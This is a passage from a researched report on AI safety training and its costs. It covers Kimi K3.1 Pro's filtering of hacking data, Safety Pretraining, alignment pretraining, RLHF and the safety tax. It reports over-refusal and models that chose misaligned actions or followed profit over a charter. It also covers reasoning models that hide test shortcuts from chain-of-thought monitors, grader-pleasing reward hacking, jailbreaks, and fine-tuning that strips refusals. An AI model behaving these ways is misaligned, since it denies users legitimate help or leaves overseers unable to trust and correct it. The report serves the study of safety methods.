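Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Most of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever succeeds. The tasks came from hundreds of fields. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the new model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

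Moonshot noticed that the model was also getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security-related text in mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

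Moonshot then compared the released model with an unfiltered version that kept the security data. In its in-house test, a model must develop working exploits for recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections on. Each exploit must let the model run code of its choice. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the released model still outperformed its predecessor.

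Removing the data doubled the failure rate after three attempts, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still succeeded on 81% of tasks, which would not reassure someone who runs the software in question. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 54% for the unfiltered model and 43% for the released one. The released model would then need four or five attempts to match the unfiltered model's success rate after three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it probably needs more attempts than that, and some tasks may remain out of reach no matter how many it makes. Still, the filtering is a modest obstacle for a patient attacker with a compute budget.

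Moonshot also stated a modest aim, to avoid releasing open weights that advance the limits of cyber capability. It says the model is behind proprietary ones that had been public for at least three months. It argues that open models also help defenders, such as people who maintain old code that rarely gets a security review. If an open model only has to stay behind closed ones, the permitted level of skill rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger closed model. But an open model can do more harm than a closed one with the same skill, because a closed model's developer can monitor users and block requests.

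The weights came out roughly on schedule. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their publication on 5 November. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. About 104 billion are active for each token, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. Even compressed, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, too much for ordinary home computers, but anyone with enough money can rent suitable machines.

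No outside group appears to have published a test of the released model's exploit skill, which leaves only Moonshot's own comparison. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) did test whether the model refuses harmful requests. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, they found that it complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once they used a jailbreak. They measured how often the model gave harmful help, not how well it writes exploits. But the result means refusal training offers little protection here, so anyone who can run the model can use whatever skill the filtering left in it.

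Maier notes that the announcement gives no information on training data or compute, so the resources the filtering required are unknown. He also mentions no comparison of the two versions on ordinary programming, so the alignment tax is unknown too.

### Why the results differ so much

Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine from the first training token, while Moonshot started from Kimi K3 and removed data only from later stages. K3 could already hack to some extent. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in a simulated attack on a company network K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and all 32 in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the same assessment gave K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. Moonshot was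 therefore withholding further hacking material from a model that had already learned from some, which is a weaker measure than filtering from scratch.

But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the released model is better at exploits than K3 even though Moonshot had removed the security data from its further training. Either the removal missed a lot or general coding practice taught the model to hack, and the second seems likely. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, work out why it fails and write a program that triggers the failure has most of the skills needed to exploit it, and removing texts about security doesn't remove those skills. Medicine and biology also overlap, but a model can learn cell biology without learning drug doses, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a filter can separate the two fields fairly cleanly.

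K3's history offers a possible counterexample. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak cyber scores may come from training on answers by Anthropic's Claude, which a US official had alleged. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would include few on that subject. If this is right, K3 went through something like an accidental data filter and ended up good at coding but much weaker at attacks, which would mean that the two skills can be separated. But this is a conjecture about training data that nobody outside Moonshot has seen. K3 may instead have had too little reinforcement learning on long tasks. Its exploit skill jumped when Moonshot added more, which fits that explanation at least as well.

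The tests also measure different things. Rathi and Radford's exams are closed-book and mostly test recall of facts, which are what a filter removes. Moonshot's exploit test gives the model the program's source code and a short hint, so it is closer to the open-book questions on which the filtered models in Deep Ignorance nearly matched the unfiltered one. A model that can read the code needs technique more than memory. The exploit test is also more realistic, since an attacker who targets open-source software has the source code too. Low scores on fact-based tests are therefore weak evidence of what a filtered model can do as an agent.

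The effect of model size is harder to determine. Rathi and Radford's trend stops at 1.8 billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro uses about 58 times as many for each token. They warn that the trend might reverse, because a large enough model could learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples found with a search tool. They want experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. The informative experiment would be to train two large models from scratch, one with the dangerous text and one without, and give both the kind of test that Moonshot used. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

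The large developers' work so far doesn't settle whether filtering holds at scale. Rathi, who is at Anthropic, and Radford cite a 2025 Anthropic project in which Chen and colleagues used a classifier to find and remove documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They describe such filtering as highly effective and robust. They also say that other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do some basic filtering of their data. But a company may filter simply because it is cheap, so the fact that several do it isn't evidence of how well it works in their largest models.

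### Can a model work out what the filter removed?

The most serious doubt about filtering at scale is that a capable enough model could in principle work out the dangerous knowledge from the general science it still has, just as people invented every existing weapon without being taught how. It may not even need to if it can search the web and understand what it finds. On this view, even a perfect filter, one that removed every dangerous fact and no harmless ones, would only delay a strong agent.

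The length of the delay probably depends on the subject. In software, an agent can try an idea, see the error and try again within seconds, so it can quickly make up for missing knowledge. Moonshot gives an example of this kind of work outside security. K3.1 Pro spent 167 rounds improving a simulated human that at first collapsed within seconds, and when one approach failed, it ran experiments on the simulator to find out why. By the end, the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds. In biology, a model can propose a laboratory procedure, but someone has to carry it out, and a failed attempt may take weeks and reveal little about what went wrong. Filtering may therefore work for longer against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. The evidence so far fits this, although the biology and medicine results come from small models that could hardly reason at all.

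Critics also argue that if models can rebuild what a filter removes, developers will need monitoring or better-behaved models anyway, and that filtering adds nothing once they have those. Rathi and Radford reply that filtering would still make monitoring easier. A model that has memorized a dangerous procedure can state it in a few lines, but one that has to work it out must reason about the subject at length, which gives a classifier much more text in which to detect it.

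This is a good argument for filtering a model that stays behind an API, where the developer can read the reasoning. It doesn't help with an open-weight model such as K3.1 Pro, where the filter has to work by making the model less capable. In Moonshot's test, the model still solved four out of five tasks.

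## Safety Pretraining: rewriting training text to shape behaviour

Filtering out a subject keeps certain facts from a model. Developers also want to influence what a model is willing to do, such as write abuse or help with fraud. To do this, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote much of the harmful training text in *Safety Pretraining* instead of only deleting it. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Their premise was that post-training only hides unsafe habits a model has already learned, so the model should learn safe habits before post-training.

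### The four steps

The first step is filtering. Two models, the open-weight Qwen 2.5 7B and a small text classifier, together score each web page from 0 (suitable for anyone) to 5 (hate speech, threats or instructions for crimes). The team preferred to flag too much rather than too little, but some of the models they tried flagged plainly harmless pages. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses because of "potential radiation exposure", and a small version of Qwen classed Christmas worksheets for kindergartens as illegal activity.

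Llama 3.1 8B, which was better at writing than at scoring, rephrases pages that score 1 to 3 as textbook chapters, podcasts or conversations between a parent and a child. Its instructions are to keep the facts, explain why the subject is sensitive and make every sentence harmless even out of context. Early prompts for summaries lost too much detail, and prompts for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked much better.

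In the third step, a language model converts each of the worst pages, those scoring 4 or 5, into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. The model also rewrites such dialogues as educational articles, which the team calls moral education.

Finally, the team tags harmful passages by inserting a special marker at random positions, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. The marker never appears in safe text. Because the model is trained to predict the next token, it learns to expect the marker in harmful text.

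A procedure called Safe Beam Search can later use those predictions to steer the model's output, in effect making the model its own safety classifier. The software keeps several partial answers at once. At each step, it extends each one with several possible next tokens and checks the probability the model then assigns to the marker. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest marker probability, then keeps the most likely of the rest.

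### From 38.8% to 8.4%

The main result of *Safety Pretraining* is a fall in attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%. Attack success is the share of harmful requests, from four standard test sets, that the model complied with. The researchers measured it after two rounds of further training. The first round taught the models to follow instructions and included examples of refusal. After it, all the models refused almost everything, even the one trained on ordinary web text. The second round used only school mathematics problems, and it made the ordinary model start complying again. The 38.8% is therefore a measure of how badly harmless retraining damages an ordinary model's refusals, and doesn't describe a freshly trained assistant.

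| Training text | Attack success after mathematics training | Average on nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rephrased pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not given |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Tags added | 8.4% | not given |

The paper reports that refusals lowered attack success by 8.5 percentage points and moral education by 5.1, although it credits moral education with the largest gain. The tags lowered it more than either, apparently in combination with Safe Beam Search. They had to be included from pretraining, because a model first trained with them during instruction training still complied with about 30% of requests.

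General scores hardly changed, but on some of the tests, models this small already scored too close to the minimum to drop much. They got 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and under 8% on school mathematics. On harmless requests that sounded harmful, the safety-pretrained models were no less helpful than the ordinary one.

### What the rewriting cost

The team had Llama rewrite over 100 billion tokens. If the rewritten text is about as long as the original, Llama had to process about 200 billion tokens in all. For comparison, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), a follow-up with the same model design and the same rewritten text, used 600 billion tokens per training run:

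Rewriting ≈ 2 × 8 billion × 200 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

Training ≈ 6 × 1.7 billion × 600 billion ≈ 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Rewriting therefore took about half as much compute as training the model. Scoring took about another 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for every 100 billion tokens that Qwen read. If Qwen read most of the training set, scoring took about as much compute as training.

Sam and colleagues used 32 H100 chips for six to seven days per training run, or about 5,000 GPU-hours. At the $2.74 an hour used earlier for Deep Ignorance, each run would cost about $14,000. Rewriting would cost about $7,000 if it ran at the same speed, but the real figure may well be higher because generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does.

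The percentages are high mainly because the protected model is smaller than the models that prepared its text. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, rewriting the same share of the text with the same Llama model would add about 0.9% to training compute, and scoring every token with Qwen would add about 2.3%. Other developers can reuse the published datasets, as Sam and colleagues did.

Safe Beam Search is more of a problem, because it adds computation to every answer. In the follow-up, the software kept ten partial answers. To have ten left after discarding half, it must check at least 20 candidates for each token, and each check takes a full pass through the model, while ordinary generation needs only one pass per token. The candidates can share each fetch of the weights from memory, so answers need not take 20 times as long, but the extra arithmetic would be very expensive on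 a busy service. A separate classifier a tenth of the model's size would add only 10% to the arithmetic of ordinary generation.

### When to start

Sam and colleagues kept the four steps the same but varied when the steps began. They introduced the modified text at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until they introduced it, they trained each model only on pages that the filter had rated safe.

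The best starting point depended on the decoding method, which is the rule for choosing each token from the model's predictions. With ordinary decoding, where the software picks at random among the ten most likely tokens, the safest models switched after 20% or 60%. After the models were retrained on mathematics, switching at about 20% was best. With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning was best.

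The researchers suggest that Safe Beam Search needs accurate predictions of the marker, and that these improve the longer a model trains on tagged text. Their probes support this, since harmful and safe text were easiest to tell apart in the activations of models trained with tags from the start. Ordinary decoding doesn't use the marker, so long exposure to it matters less. In that case, a model that learns general language first may absorb the safety material more deeply, while one trained on it too early may learn only shallow rules. This second explanation is more speculative, and the researchers leave it for future work.

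An earlier start also means more safety text in total, but the amount alone can't explain the results with ordinary decoding, because the models with the most safety text were not the safest. The advice on timing is less clear for automated jailbreaks. Safe Beam Search worked best against them in models that had switched after 20% or 60%, while timing made no clear difference with ordinary decoding. The team seems to have trained only one model for each schedule, so small differences between 20% and 60% may be due to chance.

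Starting early didn't reduce general ability. The average score was 37.2% with a start at 0%, compared with 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text.

### Why removing toxic text can backfire

Keeping only safe text worked poorly in both projects. In the first it raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%, and in the second it produced the least safe models straight after pretraining. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had earlier found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at identifying it. It is harder to train a model to refuse abuse that it cannot recognise.

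*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested the opposite approach by adding text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to a clean dataset. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the more toxic its output became. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more 4chan text ended up less toxic. Probes also detected toxicity more accurately in those models' activations, which suggests that steering worked better because the models represented toxicity more clearly.

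Filtering knowledge doesn't seem to have this drawback. Rathi and Radford found that a model with medical tokens removed was easier to train to refuse health questions, and Deep Ignorance found that filtering out biothreat text held up well against retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues took two models from the Safety Pretraining project, one trained on ordinary text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests and tested them on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, and not consistently. It was also much more vulnerable to one attack that used only the prompt. These results apply only to filtering, because the filtered model apparently wasn't trained with the rephrased text, refusals or tags.

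The result fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no specialised knowledge, so a model can learn either behaviour from almost any source, or from a few examples.

Their comparison doesn't establish this. The biology models had four times as many parameters as the toxicity models, and the filters and tests also differed. A fair test would train models of one size on the same dataset, removing text on a technical subject for some and an equal amount of text showing a kind of behaviour for others. It would then retrain each model on the removed text and count the tokens needed to match an unfiltered model. The test should score willingness and accuracy separately, because a model can comply with a request and still get the science wrong. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour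 should return almost at once and the knowledge much more slowly. If a filtered behaviour stayed absent through long retraining, that would count against the hypothesis.

### Training on text about AI

A model's training text also includes descriptions of AI systems, often behaving badly, in both fiction and safety research. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models imitate these descriptions. It compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version had ordinary text, and another had most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had about 1% synthetic text added, which described AI systems behaving well in one version and badly in the other.

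The test gave the model a scenario and two possible actions, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one loyal to itself. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering lowered this to 31%, and adding stories of good behaviour lowered it to 9%. Adding stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51%.

The team had written thousands of synthetic documents around each of these test questions, so the 9% might partly reflect training on material close to the test. But on 1,503 other questions with no such documents, the good stories still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. The bad stories made no difference on these questions, so the evidence that they do harm is weaker. Filtering still lowered the rate, to 22%, which suggests that it can shift some propensities, though the shift might not survive hostile retraining.

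When both models had the same post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained with good stories did so 9% of the time. Each full run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $55,000 at the same rental price. A developer may not need a full run, because adding the stories only in the final billion tokens of training, about 0.2% of the total, gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the stories were included throughout. Scores on seven general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

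These models were too weak to act as agents, so the test shows only which action they would pick from a list. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used models of up to 110 billion parameters to test what happens when later training opposes the earlier training. In its fictional setting, a model decides which ship to send on a trading run, and can either obey a charter of seven rules or maximise profit.

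They first trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

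Rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated also carried over poorly. Even when every fine-tuning example followed the charter, the largest model obeyed two such rules only 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than the published ones. Still, real post-training sometimes rewards the opposite behaviour, if only by accident, and the earlier evidence of durability didn't test this because it came from retraining on harmless material such as mathematics.

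The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of post-training. In a smaller model, they raised rule-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting phrases from it, and then chose the more profitable ship anyway.

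## InstructGPT and later post-training: changing behaviour through the weights

Training on text about well-behaved AI can improve a model's behaviour, and later training can strengthen or undo that improvement. RLHF is the best-known way to shape behaviour in later training. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports the compute, the number of labellers and the losses in performance, so InstructGPT is still a useful case for costs even though the model is long out of date.

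### How RLHF works

The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

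The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate language model with 6 billion parameters that gives any answer a score, r. The difference between two scores stands for the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

Probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the contractors' actual choices.

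In the last step, reinforcement learning, the main model answers prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person rates these answers. The reward model is only an imperfect copy of the contractors' judgement, so a model that chases its score too hard may find answers that score well and that people would dislike. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training maximises the average of:

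r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)) + γ × log π(z)

Here x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. π is the probability the model now gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. In the last term, z is a passage of ordinary pretraining text, so the model also earns credit for predicting such text well. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

If an answer has 100 tokens and the model has become twice as likely to choose each of them, the penalty is 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.4. The change is a net gain only if it raises the reward by more than that.

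### Under 2% of the pretraining compute

Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3's pretraining took almost exactly ten times the compute of one Deep Ignorance model, so at the same chip speed and 2026 rental price, it would cost roughly ten times as much.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Share of pretraining | Cost at 2026 rental prices |
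|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% | about $430,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% | about $600 |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% | about $7,000 |

The two post-training runs together use 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. The actual figure for reinforcement learning would be somewhat higher, because the model has to generate answers as it trains.

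Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went on pretraining text, which the team added to limit the damage that RLHF did to the model's other abilities. The model produced 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning, and for each one the team mixed in eight examples of this text, about two million in all. If each example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, training on them took 6 × 175 billion × 4.1 billion ≈ 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 50 petaflop/s-days, which leaves only about 10 for changing the model's behaviour.

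The 1.8% figure is a poor guide to 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) says that leading developers are massively scaling up reinforcement learning, but it gives no share of compute. Moonshot gave none for Kimi K3.1 Pro either, although most of that model's added training was reinforcement learning. Much of the newer training also relies little on human feedback, since an automatic grader can check whether a program works or a sum is right.

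### What the labels cost

At 2026 prices, the contractors' time for InstructGPT would cost far more than the chips. *The Economics of Alignment*, an article on a personal blog, puts the price of one human comparison at $0.30 to $0.67, or $300,000 to $670,000 for a million. These figures leave out management, quality checks and weeks or months of delay. The upper price dates from 2024, so the current price may differ.

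InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, which would cost $60,000 to $800,000 at those prices. The top of the range is surely too high, because ranking nine answers is quicker than judging 36 pairs separately. But even $60,000 is more than eight times the $7,000 for reinforcement learning, and it doesn't include the 13,000 written demonstrations, which each take longer than a ranking. Ouyang and colleagues could still describe the combined cost of data and compute as a fraction of GPT-3's, because pretraining GPT-3 on 2020 chips cost millions of dollars. The same computation has since become much cheaper, but human labour hasn't.

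That gives developers a strong reason to have a language model make the comparisons. The same blog article puts the price of AI feedback at one eleventh that of human feedback, or about six cents a pair based on the upper price for human feedback. At that rate, InstructGPT's rankings would cost at most about $70,000.

Human labels are not a very high standard to match. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money the team had one person label most comparisons. An AI labeller is more consistent, but it will presumably repeat the same mistake across the whole dataset, whereas 40 people would have made different ones.

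### How much of the spending is for safety?

Little of InstructGPT's budget went on preventing misuse. The team told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluation. Most prompts asked for ordinary work, such as writing (46%) and brainstorming (11%). Ouyang and colleagues did not train the model to refuse harmful requests, leaving that for later.

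Nobody can calculate safety's exact share from these figures, because contractors rank answers on all their qualities at once. A contractor who ranks a polite, accurate answer above a rude, false one helps make the model both safer and more useful. Most of the 1.8% is best attributed to improving the product, which also made it somewhat safer.

In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The finding surprised the team, which warns that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. If it is right, reinforcement learning may account for only a small part of Gemini's safety spending, and counting its full cost as safety spending would greatly overstate the total. In InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning used far less compute than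 reinforcement learning.

Safety training can be very cheap when a developer does it as a separate step. In *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the whole run consisted of five passes over 1,000 examples of harmful questions and refusals. It took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips, or at most two GPU-hours, which costs a few dollars. Writing the examples and testing the result would cost more. The greater drawback was the model's loss of performance, which the section on reasoning below explains.

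### Conduct that nobody specified

RLHF trains a model on examples of better and worse answers, so it doesn't need a definition of the dangerous subject, as a data filter does. The model may extend the pattern to cases that no policy mentions. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, though the team judged this from examples and didn't measure it. The team measured how well reward models generalise to new people. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors.

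The training had a large effect on general behaviour. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

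The results on toxic language show what the model had mainly learned, which was to do as it was told. An automatic toxicity score from 0 to 1 gave these averages for the largest models:

| Instruction to the model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Ouyang and colleagues call this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. Later developers added refusals to the examples, but what RLHF covers still depends on what the raters reward. InstructGPT's raters were about 40 mostly English-speaking contractors, largely in the United States and South-East Asia, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written.

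### What InstructGPT lost, and how pretraining text helped

RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests. These are the scores of the largest models when the prompt included a few worked examples. Each test has its own scale, but higher is better on all of them.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining text | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
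| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the losses and hardly changed how much contractors liked the answers. Strengthening the drift penalty did not have the same effect. In tests on the smallest model, raising the penalty's weight, β, to 100 times its usual value still didn't recover the scores, and reward fell considerably. Training for twice as long gradually lowered the scores, even with the pretraining text.

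Without worked examples in the prompt, the score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 15.2 despite the pretraining text. A model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 15.8, so the loss probably begins with training on the demonstrations. Part of the loss may come from style, because the test compares the words of an answer with the expected ones, and a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose marks for a correct answer.

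Ouyang and colleagues cared about these losses partly because developers may not adopt a safety technique with a high alignment tax. They concluded that RLHF's alignment tax was low.

### Safety training and reasoning

The tax looks much higher in models that reason at length before answering. Huang and colleagues took s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by training a chat model to reason, and trained it to refuse harmful questions using two datasets. In the first, each response is a short, fixed passage of reasoning followed by a refusal. The second, SafeChain, has long reasoning before each answer. The team tested each version on mathematics, PhD-level science and 1,000 harmful questions.

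| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance doesn't drop. By that definition, the tax was 7.1 percentage points for SafeChain and 30.9 for the short refusals, which was more than the model had gained from learning to reason.

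This is probably close to a worst case. Huang and colleagues trained only on refusals, without the kind of ordinary text that protected InstructGPT. One of their datasets also contained 1,000 examples of brief thinking, which is poor training for a model that solves problems by thinking at length. One of the three reasoning tests has only 30 questions, so a few wrong answers move the average.

The trade-off also varies more between models than the name "tax" suggests. When Huang's team used SafeChain on a second reasoning model, from DeepSeek, its science score fell by only one point, and harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, LIMO, the science score fell by eight points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the team suspects that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model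 would write anyway.

Later researchers have looked for ways to lower the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning or taking safety examples from an existing reasoning model. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning can give a better trade-off, which suggests that Huang's short refusals had problems besides their length. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then applies reinforcement learning to examples of moderate difficulty. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier remedies reduced the loss in performance, but a slight loss remained.

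Reasoning does not necessarily make a model less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. It also found that post-training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, may systematically weaken safety. These findings are consistent if the harm comes from training a model to reason on examples that leave out safety, as seems to have happened with s1.1-32B.

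### Refusing too much

Huang and colleagues measured harmful answers and reasoning scores, but did not test whether the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model that refused every request would score 0% for harmful answers, so the model that scored 0.8% could still be refusing many harmless questions. Some refusals might also have contributed to its low reasoning score.

InstructGPT has no over-refusal rate to report either, because it wasn't trained to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model trained to refuse might also refuse innocuous requests, and they saw a milder version of this problem in InstructGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect this came from telling contractors to reward humility.

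Over-refusal can be severe. At one point, the small models in the Safety Pretraining project refused almost everything. Commercial models presumably refuse far less often, since customers would otherwise leave, but the project doesn't report a refusal rate for a commercial model.

### How little it takes to remove refusals

The table for s1.1-32B also gives reason to doubt the original chat model's tamper resistance. That model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the harmful questions. After other researchers trained it on about 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems, without intending to make it less safe, the figure rose to 60.4%. Training on school mathematics had a similar effect on the models in the Safety Pretraining project.

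Removing refusals should be even easier than adding them. Huang and colleagues needed at most two GPU-hours to add them, and there is no obvious reason why removing them should take more. O'Brien and colleagues noted that attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Refusal training also leaves the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker doesn't need to teach it anything new.

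With open weights, refusal training therefore protects mainly against people who don't bother to retrain the model. Unlearning and circuit breaking are meant to build more durable protection into the weights.

### When a penalty hides the behaviour

The failures so far come from too little safety training or from later training that undoes it. Safety training can also meet its goal and still leave the developer worse off. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to use a shortcut to pass a test.

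If the developer applies a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning as well, even by mistake, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. The number of shortcuts it openly discusses would drop either way, so a developer who looked only at that number would think the penalty was working. But if the model had only stopped writing about shortcuts, it would still be taking them, and they would be harder to find.

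Anthropic has made this kind of mistake at least twice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic took a long time to notice it. A separate error had exposed a smaller amount in Opus 4.6. Avoiding such errors takes hardly any compute, but engineers have to check what each penalty applies to, and compute figures don't include their time.

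### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly. A model can earn those rewards by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader scores highly and producing that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart.

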